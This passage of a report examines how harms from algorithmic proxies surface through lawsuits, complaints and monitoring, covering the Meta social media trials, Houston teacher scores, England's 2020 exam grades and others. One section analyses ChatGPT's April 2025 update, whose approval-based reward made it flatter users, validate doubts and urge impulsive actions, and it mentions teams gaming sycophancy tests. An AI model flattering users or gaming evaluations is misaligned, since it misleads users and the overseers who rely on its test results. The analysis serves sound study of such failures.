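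Her lawyers had to avoid Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) explains that they argued the products themselves were defective, regardless of who had written the posts. The alleged defects were infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay, constant notifications and "beauty filters" that alter a user's face.

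Design and content are hard to separate in practice. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies repeatedly objected during the five-week trial to questions that came close to content. Separating the two would be even harder in a claim about a ranking algorithm, because such an algorithm chooses content. Infinite scroll suits the theory better because it works the same way whatever the posts contain. The K.G.M. case therefore provides less information about ranking targets than the Facebook Files do, and more about the surrounding features.

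### What the jury saw

Zuckerberg testified on 18 February 2026. Mark Lanier, K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, questioned him about internal documents. CNN's *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) and WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describe these documents, and the table lists four of them.

| Date | Content |
|---|---|
| 2015 | An estimate that more than 4 million Instagram users were under 13, including about 30% of all 10- to 12-year-olds in the United States |
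| 2018 | A statement that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens" |
| 2020 | A finding that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back |
| 2022 | "Milestones" for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026 |

WSKG and Michigan Public report the 2020 finding differently. WSKG says it compared 11-year-olds with older users of Meta's apps, which would mean that children return more readily than adults. Michigan Public says it compared Instagram with competing apps, which would mean that Instagram retains children better than its rivals do. Readers would need to check the exhibit itself to know which is right.

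The documents about time spent on the app matter most here. In one, Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, wrote that short videos had pushed time spent to record levels and that he personally hoped to get on track to pass TikTok. Zuckerberg told the jury that time spent was a proxy for measuring Instagram's success against competitors. He said the company used to set goals for time spent but now concentrated on "utility and value". He also denied that the milestones were goals, saying, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see."

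The distinction between a goal and an expectation is fair. A forecast in a planning document does not show what Instagram's ranking model was trained to predict, or that any team kept a feature because it added minutes. But staff can also feel pressure from an expected figure, especially if their managers review it. Stepanov's memo about the MSI metric is stronger evidence on this kind of question because it recorded the condition that a proposed fix had to meet.

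Zuckerberg's main defence of engagement was that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. YouTube relied on a similar assumption when it adopted watch time. The assumption is plausible for most users, but it fails for the kind of user K.G.M. said she was. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she withdrew from her family and friends. The number of minutes spent on an app can be much the same for someone who cannot stop and someone who is enjoying herself. A company could try to tell them apart by asking users whether they wish they had spent less time on the app.

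The evidence on beauty filters showed more clearly what the company knew. Experts Meta had consulted concluded that the filters could harm girls' view of their bodies. Zuckerberg decided to allow the filters without recommending them, and told the jury that removing them would have been "paternalistic". An employee with two teenage daughters had emailed him to record her disagreement. The filters were not a proxy for anything, but the exchange shows that a trial can add to the evidence in documents, because Lanier could put the experts' warning to Zuckerberg and get his reason for the decision.

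### The dispute over causation

Meta and Google argued that K.G.M.'s problems had other causes. They pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. They also argued that nobody had shown scientifically that social media causes mental illness.

The jury had to decide whether the companies' conduct was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The apps did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one, so jurors could accept that she had suffered abuse and still find for her.

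On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, making Meta's share $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the award suggests that the jurors took the evidence about executives' knowledge seriously.

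The verdict is weaker evidence about the apps' effects on teenagers in general. A civil jury in California decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and only nine of the twelve jurors need to agree. This jury heard evidence about one plaintiff, with no comparison group, and gave no reasons. The verdict does not show how much of the harm came from autoplay and how much from filters, or whether a feed with a different ranking target would have hurt her less. It also does not refute research that finds a small average effect.

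A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico set a penalty of $375 million against Meta, which the state had sued under its consumer protection law. The jury found that the company had misled people about the safety of its platforms and had failed to protect children from sexual predators. Press reports often pair the two verdicts, but the New Mexico case did not depend on showing that design features had made one user ill. Later proceedings before a judge brought the total to $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). A further New Mexico penalty of $25 billion, in October 2026, concerned data privacy.

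### What happened after the verdict

Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused on 9 June, as CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reported. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. By late October both companies had appealed, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026), a Reuters overview of the litigation.

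If the appeal court decides that Section 230 does cover features such as infinite scroll, it could overturn the verdict without disputing any fact about Instagram. The exhibits would remain public either way, so for an investigator they are a longer-lasting result of the trial than the award.

The next cases in Los Angeles produced less evidence because their trials did not take place. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. settled with TikTok, Snap and YouTube in the summer, then dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing. In August another teenager settled with TikTok and dropped her claims against the other companies. Two more plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., reached jury selection at the end of October. Then Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled, as Novak Jones (2026) reported for Reuters in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials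 in March 2027.

More than 3,300 such suits are pending in California's state courts, and one has ended in a verdict. Settlements can bring plaintiffs money sooner and without the risk of an appeal, but they also cut off testimony. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, was due to testify in what would have been the company's first trial in this litigation, but did not because Snap settled. TikTok and Snap had also settled with K.G.M. before her trial, for undisclosed sums. As a result, the public knows much more about how Instagram's managers discussed teenagers than about how Snapchat's or TikTok's did. That difference reflects who settled and when, so it doesn't show which app does more harm.

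Dropped claims are also ambiguous. R.K.C. might have withdrawn because his case against Meta was weak, or because he had received enough from the other companies and did not want to face a trial.

Public bodies find it harder to keep a settlement secret. A small school district in eastern Kentucky was to have the first trial among more than 1,000 suits by school districts, but it settled with all four companies before June. Public records later showed that the district was due to receive $27 million.

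### The states' trial

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in 2023. They alleged that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hid risks it knew about, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law. According to the California Attorney General's office (2026), the states defeated Meta's attempt to have the suit dismissed in 2024, the court denied summary judgment in June 2026, and the trial began on 18 August. The states needed about three years to reach a jury, even with public lawyers and budgets.

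At the trial, the states accused Meta of covering up internal research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. The states also confronted Mosseri with a figure for how many teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature he had promoted in public. An internal document put it at 1.8% (Mondaq, *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation*, 2026).

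The 1.8% figure means that about 18 in every 1,000 teenagers used a tool that Meta offered to address harm, though it does not measure harm itself. Researchers outside the company could not have calculated it, since only Meta knew who had switched the tool on.

The trial was supposed to last about six weeks, but in its second week, on 26 August, the two sides announced a settlement of $17 billion over ten years, subject to the court's approval. Novak Jones later put Meta's settlements with nearly all the states at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta denied the states' allegations.

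Meta also agreed to change its products. WLRN's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6am, hidden like counts on minors' posts, and an optional feed that does not use a personalised algorithm. These terms restrict the use of the proxy but do not set a different goal for the personalised feed, so a teenager who keeps that feed may still see posts chosen for engagement for up to two hours a day.

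One term provides for an independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information and the right to talk to the attorneys general, which could produce evidence for years. The auditor will see something closer to what Obermeyer and colleagues saw than anything K.G.M.'s lawyers could show a jury. However, what the auditor tells the attorneys general is not automatically public.

### Documents marked as legal advice

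Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. It exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers. A company can abuse it by routing ordinary research through its legal department and then withholding the results.

Plaintiffs in the federal litigation accuse Meta of abusing attorney-client privilege to withhold documents. In September 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company to re-examine 300 documents it had withheld or redacted. *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", an abbreviation lawyers use when logging privileged documents. In October the judge refused to let Meta use an AI tool to recheck 170,000 documents, and the company agreed to a review under an independent special master,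 according to *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026).

The plaintiffs asked for sanctions on 13 November. They said Meta's own review had so far found that about 93% of the documents were wrongly withheld or redacted. They had received tens of thousands of new files more than a year and a half after the deadline and three months before a trial due in February 2027. They want the judge to tell the jury about this and to limit Meta's ability to contest the evidence.

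Meta called the motion a litigation tactic built on routine disputes. Its lawyers said they had acted in good faith and that the released files were a small fraction of the documents Meta had produced. If there were 50,000 new files, they would be about 2% of 2.4 million, but that percentage is a poor guide to their importance. A company has most reason to withhold the documents that would hurt it most, and these files could include the only study of a particular harm.

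Lawyers may also change a document before anyone has a reason to withhold it. In August the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before Mosseri saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He testified that he hadn't known about this, according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. Removing the data would have made it harder to prove later that Mosseri knew about the problem. It also kept him from seeing figures that might have persuaded him to order a change.

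Redactions can be removed as a case proceeds. Filings unredacted in the autumn describe Meta rejecting internal proposals to study its effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. They also describe an aim to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. The refusals are relevant to whether companies avoid research that could be used against them.

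### Houston's secret teacher scores

The social media plaintiffs wanted a company's documents. In Houston, Texas, teachers wanted the calculation itself.

The Houston Independent School District judged teachers partly by EVAAS, a "value-added" system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with average growth across the state. In a much simplified version, if the statewide pattern predicts that a class will gain ten points and the class gains seven, the teacher's score is minus three. Test-score growth was a proxy for the intended goal, good teaching. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts.

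The teachers' union and several teachers sued. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores it received. Even a known mistake was hard to correct. The district had told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might alter everyone else's scores.

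In May 2017 federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District that the secrecy claim could go to trial. The teachers had a legally protected interest in their jobs but no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, which could deny them due process. He rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be lawful, because the Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's aim, which even a crude measure could provide.

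He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets either. He reasoned that if a public body makes such decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to stop it from using the algorithm that way. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees.

The teachers won protection from scores they could not verify, but the suit did not test whether the scores were a good proxy for teaching quality. If SAS had published its code, a teacher could have confirmed that a score of minus three was calculated correctly, but a good teacher with a difficult class might still have received that score. Testing the proxy would have required comparing the scores with another measure, such as classroom observations. The constitutional argument also applies only to public bodies, so staff at a private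 school could not have used it.

### What Idaho's case cost

Idaho used a formula to set yearly Medicaid care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many of the budgets fell sharply, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

Experts could then examine how the state had built the formula. The state had discarded about two thirds of its historical records because they were incomplete or made no sense, and had fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 the court held that the system was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

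The case reportedly took more than $40,000 in expert fees and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, about a year's full-time work for one lawyer. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost $400,000, about ten times the expert fees. About 4,000 people depended on the programme, so the lawyers spent roughly half an hour per person affected. An individual whose budget was cut by a few thousand dollars could not have justified the expense alone.

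The Idaho case is better evidence about the cost of lawsuits than about proxies, because the defects at issue were partly errors in the data and the formula, which a state could correct while keeping the same target. Proving that a proxy had failed could well cost more, since the experts would also need a measure to compare it with, and someone would have to collect that data.

### Could liability do the job alone?

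Some people argue that reporting rules are unnecessary because companies that expect to pay for harm will look for it themselves. This argument has some force, since Meta agreed to time limits for teenagers and an outside auditor only after years of litigation. Neither Haugen's disclosures nor the academic audits had produced comparable changes.

How well the incentive works depends on how many harmed people recover anything. Suppose each suffers a loss of H dollars and a fraction q of them sue successfully for an award of D. The company then expects to pay q × D for each person harmed. For this to equal the full loss, the award must be

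D = H/q

The Los Angeles jury valued K.G.M.'s loss at $3 million and awarded $6 million in total. If half of the people harmed in the same way recovered as much, total payments would match the total harm. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $30 million. Settlements effectively raise the share of people who recover, and the states' agreement adds considerably to the total, but no award is large enough if none of the people harmed recover anything.

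For patient B, who never hears about the cost score, q is almost zero. If B did find out, a court would ask whether the programme owed B a place, and whether a place would have prevented the later illness. A lawyer would have to pay experts to answer the second question for a claim that might be worth very little. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that thousands of patients were ranked too low without proving what would have happened to any one of them.

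State attorneys general avoid some of these obstacles. They have public money and do not need an injured individual as plaintiff, and they can claim that a company deceived consumers without proving that an app made a particular child ill. Such a claim does require a misleading statement or omission, so an operator that had never studied the harm and had promised nothing about it would be harder to sue. Public lawyers also cannot pursue every case. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations abandoned an algorithm within hours of someone discovering the harm, while others kept using theirs for years.

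Lawsuits are also slow to reveal what a company already knows. When Lanier questioned Zuckerberg about the estimate that 30% of American 10- to 12-year-olds used Instagram, the estimate was 11 years old, and the children it counted had become adults of about K.G.M.'s age.

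## Using complaints and the operator's own monitoring

Lawsuits can take years to reveal a harm, but the people affected can sometimes expose one within days. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because the new version flattered users. In August 2020 England dropped a method of calculating exam grades four days after pupils received their results. In both cases people could see the output and tell that it looked wrong. Patients whom a cost score ranks too low for a care programme see no output, so the operator is usually better placed to notice a wrong ranking.

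### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI published two post-mortems on the update. The second and fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. In the last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

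The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among other things, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users rate answers with. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited the effect of this preference.

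A made-up example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. If that weight falls to 50% and nothing else changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

The case meets the tests for a proxy failure fairly well. User approval was a proxy, and OpenAI had already stated a different purpose in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise). Besides praising users excessively, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

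The diagnosis is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The post-mortem reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the evidence is weaker than that of Obermeyer and colleagues, who retrained a model on a different label.

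### Good test results and a bad feeling

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it.

The A/B test relied on ratings from the same buttons, along with usage patterns and users' choices between answers shown side by side. A model trained partly to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so the result was weak evidence that the model didn't flatter users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

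Some expert testers had spent time talking to the model and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their comments were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because testers may have vague reservations about many updates that turn out well. OpenAI does not report how often that happens. But the testers were judging the model against the company's stated principles, so their opinion was the only evidence in the process that did not depend on user approval or a fixed set of tasks.

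### Four days in April

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

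Users had noticed the problem too. One complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". By 30 April several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had contacted Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI. OpenAI's account does not distinguish between what the company learned from public complaints and what it saw in its own data, so it is unclear which came first.

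The flattery was easy to spot because users could compare ChatGPT's new answers with the previous week's, or with their own opinion of an idea it had just called brilliant. ChatGPT also had about 500 million weekly users, so many people saw the change at the same time and could compare examples online.

The users at most risk may have been the least likely to complain. Someone who believes he has a special destiny may take ChatGPT's agreement as confirmation and press thumbs-up. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an online commentary, cites press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the April update made this much worse but that the pattern was older. The accounts are anecdotes and cannot show how often this happened, but they suggest that complaints reveal a sudden change better than a steady harm. If the flattery had increased gradually over a year, users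 would have had no sharp contrast to notice.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but still a proxy, because a person can be content with flattery for months.

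In its second post-mortem, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It would act on testers' judgement even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

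Letting testers' judgement stop a launch best addresses what went wrong in April. Announcing updates should make complaints more useful, because users can then link a change in the answers to a change in the model. But these are the company's own commitments, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps them, because OpenAI does not say in either post how much sycophancy would lead it to withhold a model.

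The rollback removed one version of the model, but there is little evidence on whether the problem persists. Neither post-mortem gives a rate of sycophancy before, during or after the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months after the rollback, responded to a newspaper article about chatbot conversations that had sent people "spiraling", but some of those conversations may have taken place before the rollback.

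*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) still listed sycophancy among the problems that appear after release. Participants in the workshops for this report, AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked how anyone could monitor sycophancy, but the report does not measure it in any model. There is good reason to keep testing for sycophancy, but these sources do not show how common it is in current models.

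### England's calculated exam grades

Pupils in England take A-level exams at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. It wanted pupils to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved, and it wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method that the exams regulator chose. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. In small and medium-sized classes, the teachers' grades counted wholly or partly. In larger ones, the model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It calculated how many pupils at the school should receive each grade, and then handed the grades out in rank order. The calculation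 was

P = c + r(q − p)

where P is the predicted share of this year's class achieving a given grade or better, and c is the share of the school's recent pupils who did. The terms q and p are national predictions for this year's and earlier pupils, based on the exams they took at about 16. The model reduced the adjustment if those earlier results were missing for many pupils, and r, which lies between 0 and 1, does this.

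In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's recent pupils had got an A*, the top grade. This year's class had slightly better earlier results, from which Ofqual predicted that 6.5% would get an A*, compared with 5.2% for the recent pupils. Ofqual added 89% of that difference to the school's 6.7%, which gave 7.9%, or about three pupils in a class of 35. The three pupils ranked highest by their teachers therefore received an A*. By the same calculation, the pupil ranked 35th failed, whatever grade the teacher had proposed. These grades were provisional, because a later step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

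The model thus used the school's past results as a proxy for each pupil's merit. The ranking showed who was better than whom, but not by how much. If nobody at a school had achieved an A* in three years and this year's class had similar earlier results, the model would predict no A* grades, and even an exceptional pupil at the top of the ranking would probably not get one.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is about as uncertain. But the test assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct. An error of one grade can also decide whether a pupil gets a university place. The model's errors were also less random than a marker's, since they were most likely to hurt strong pupils at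 schools with weak results.

### Thirteen to seventeen August

Pupils received their calculated grades on 13 August, and Ofqual published its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) the same day. Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model set 39.1% below the teachers' grades (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more). It left 58.7% unchanged and raised about 2.2%.

The 39.1% is not an error rate, because the teachers' grades were an imperfect measure. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) reports that these grades would have increased the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some of the lowered grades must therefore have been closer than the teachers' grades to what pupils would have achieved in an exam.

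Ofqual's tables also showed that the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. One likely reason is that the model gave more weight to teachers' optimistic grades in small classes, for which it had too little data. Small classes were common in subjects such as Latin and German and rare in subjects such as psychology. The tables do not separate this effect from other differences between schools.

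Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found similar levels of adjustment across socio-economic groups, so the model did not simply mark down poorer pupils. The gap between teachers' and final grades was larger for better-off pupils at grades A and A*, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades.

Pupils could object at once because they knew that a model had set their grades and many had something to compare the results with. Teachers estimate grades for university applicants, so an applicant with an estimate of A and a result of C had an obvious reason to question the result. Pupils could also compare grades with classmates, who got their results the same morning. Ofqual published the formula that day, so anyone who suspected that their school's past results had affected their grade could confirm that the model used them.

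A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award the teachers' grades to 17 August. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) explains that pupils ultimately received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This helped everyone whose grade the model had lowered, but it also led to the increase in national results that Ofqual had tried to prevent. It did not show which grades had been right. An autumn exam series offered a partial check, but only for pupils who chose to take it, after months away from school.

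### Three conditions for useful complaints

The two cases suggest that complaints can reveal a proxy failure if people know that a system has acted on them, have something to compare its output with, and can find others in the same position. The table applies these conditions to four groups.

| Affected people | Know that a system acted on them | Can compare its output with something | Can find others |
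|---|---|---|---|
| English pupils in 2020 | Yes | Teachers' estimates | Yes, among classmates |
| ChatGPT users in April 2025 | Yes | Earlier answers and their own judgement | Yes, online |
| Nursing home patients assessed with nH Predict | Often not | Their doctor's opinion | Mostly through lawyers, nursing homes or reporters |
| Patients ranked too low by the healthcare-cost algorithm | No | No | No |

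Finding other affected people matters because a single bad result usually has an innocent explanation. One pupil's teacher may have been too generous, and one flattering answer may be a fluke. Suppose an algorithm refuses a service to 10% of applicants in one town and 5% in the next. A refused applicant can't detect this from their own letter, which is the same in both towns. But records of 1,000 applicants from each town would show 100 refusals in one and 50 in the other, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

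Complaints alone do not provide those figures, because they leave out everyone who did not complain. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or if they don't know that they can. The number of complaints therefore depends on how easy it is to complain as well as on how much harm there is. Pooling complaints in a reporting regime would help find other cases, but someone would still need to know how many people the system had affected.

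Complaints also rarely reveal what caused the harm. ChatGPT's users could show that it flattered them, but they learned about the new reward signal only because OpenAI disclosed it. In England the cause was much easier to find, because Ofqual published a detailed account of the model on the day pupils got their results.

### What an operator has to measure

To find a failure that the people affected cannot see, an operator has to collect data on the outcome the proxy is meant to stand for, as well as on the proxy itself, and keep collecting it after launch.

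An operator can monitor an algorithm's effects with a holdout group, a random sample of users who keep the old version, or go without the algorithm, for months after everyone else has changed. Because the group is chosen at random, a lasting difference between it and other users is good evidence of the algorithm's effect. An A/B test works the same way but often ends at launch, before slow effects can appear.

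The group has to be large enough. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups give a certain answer in a survey, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move it, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people surveyed. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's holdout group and 68% of its other users say that last month's advice served them well. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points, so a gap of two points is probably real. With 500 in each, it is 2.9 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. For a product with 500 million users, two points would be 10 million people.

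Comparing a holdout group with other users cannot measure effects that reach both, such as angrier posts from publishers who have adapted to a ranking system. Operators may also be reluctant to keep a large group on an older version they believe is worse.

The yardstick may come from user surveys, such as those in which Facebook's users said in 2018 that their feeds had got worse. Asking a chatbot's users whether they liked an answer would only duplicate what the thumbs-up button measures. Asking them some weeks later whether the advice had worked would be better, as would having specialists rate a sample of conversations. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when they are unhappy.

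Other measures take time to collect. A hospital can check a risk score against patients' health a year later, but by then it has already used the score to decide who gets extra care. Rao and colleagues quote research which found that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A chatbot company may never learn whether a user quit a job on the chatbot's advice. To find out, the company would have to track people for longer and keep more of their personal data.

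### Why monitoring falls short

NIST's report surveys these difficulties broadly, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants. Most of its evidence is expert opinion, so it shows which obstacles practitioners recognise but not how common each one is. It focuses mainly on generative AI, such as chatbots, but many of the points also apply to older prediction software.

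Participants said they lacked agreed standards on what to monitor, and that it was often unclear how to respond to an anomaly. They asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation from it should prompt action. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it had a warning from its testers but no rule on how much weight to give it.

Different operators also hold different parts of the evidence. A company that builds a model may not know how its customers use it, and the customers may know little about how the company trained it. Logs that could connect this evidence may contain personal data or fall under confidentiality agreements.

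Some participants named Goodhart's law as an obstacle to monitoring itself. If managers reward a team for a low sycophancy score, the team may learn to pass the test without making the model more candid. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data are plentiful. Operators can collect millions of clicks and ratings very cheaply, so these tend to dominate monitoring even when staff know they are poor measures of the goal.

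Incentives are perhaps the hardest obstacle to remove. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and a company that finds a harm may face legal claims and bad publicity. Workshop participants noted a lack of incentives to report incidents and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

### Failures that operators fix quietly

If OpenAI had listened to its testers in April 2025, it could have withheld the update and corrected it. Users would have been better off, but there would probably have been no post-mortem, and other companies would have learned nothing about the risks of training on thumbs-up ratings. They would probably also learn nothing from a harm that an operator discovers after launch and removes before anyone complains.

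OpenAI explained the flattery after it had become a big news story. Willison thought it notable that the first post-mortem existed at all, though he found it thin. He was happier with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). Companies find outages easier to report because an outage has a start and an end. Most proxy failures appear slowly, but the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes to an OpenAI model, was a discrete event. Hugging Face disclosed it in the week it was detected (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

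An operator that catches a failure early has little reason to tell anyone, and failures fixed quietly seldom make the news. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The cases that reach the public are mostly ones that the operator's own monitoring missed or caught too late, so we cannot tell from them how often that monitoring works.

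## Comparing the channels across many cases

Four studies count what happened across dozens or hundreds of cases. None is limited to proxy failures, and none counts who noticed each problem first. But they show which channels were active before an organisation withdrew an algorithm, and who investigated once a harm was public.

### Why governments dropped 61 systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). They asked experts in each country for examples and searched news stories, government documents and organisations' websites. Public bodies stopped 31 of the systems after they were in use, nine after a pilot and three during development, and banned the other 18 in advance.

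The researchers then recorded the factors behind each decision. The table shows the six most common.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

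Including four rarer factors, the total is 147, or about 2.4 per system. "Legal action" is broader than it sounds, because nine of the 19 cases were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing.

Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 involved a government review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both. Across all 61 systems, critical media coverage accompanied almost every critical government review. In Canada, for example, privacy commissioners began a joint investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI after press reports, and the company then stopped offering its service there. It would be arbitrary to credit only the press or only the commissioners for that outcome.

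These factors are reasons for cancelling a system, which may differ from how anyone discovered the problem. An agency that doubted its software might have found errors in its own data or read about them in a newspaper, and the study would record the same factor either way. The study also does not compare cancelled systems with those that agencies kept. If reporters had also criticised hundreds of the systems that were kept, press coverage would look much less effective at getting systems cancelled. That comparison is hard to make because most governments publish no register of their systems.

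Most of the 61 systems were probably not proxy failures. Policing and justice account for 32, including 16 decisions to stop using facial recognition, where critics objected to misidentification or to surveillance itself. Only four systems were in education, where test scores serve as proxies, and only one was in health, where medical costs do.

In one of the less dramatic but encouraging cases, the German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an outside review of predictive policing software during a trial, and the review informed the state's decision not to adopt it. Checks like this may be fairly common, but a study that relies on experts' memories and web searches will find few of them.

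### How quickly owners gave up

Of the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 had led an organisation to abandon its algorithm in at least one place. Most of those organisations did so by choice. Whenever a court or an enforcement agency forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. This doesn't prove that going to court causes the delay, because the most stubborn organisations tend to be the ones taken to court. Campaigners have little reason to sue an organisation that has already agreed to stop.

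The study gives detailed dates for three cases.

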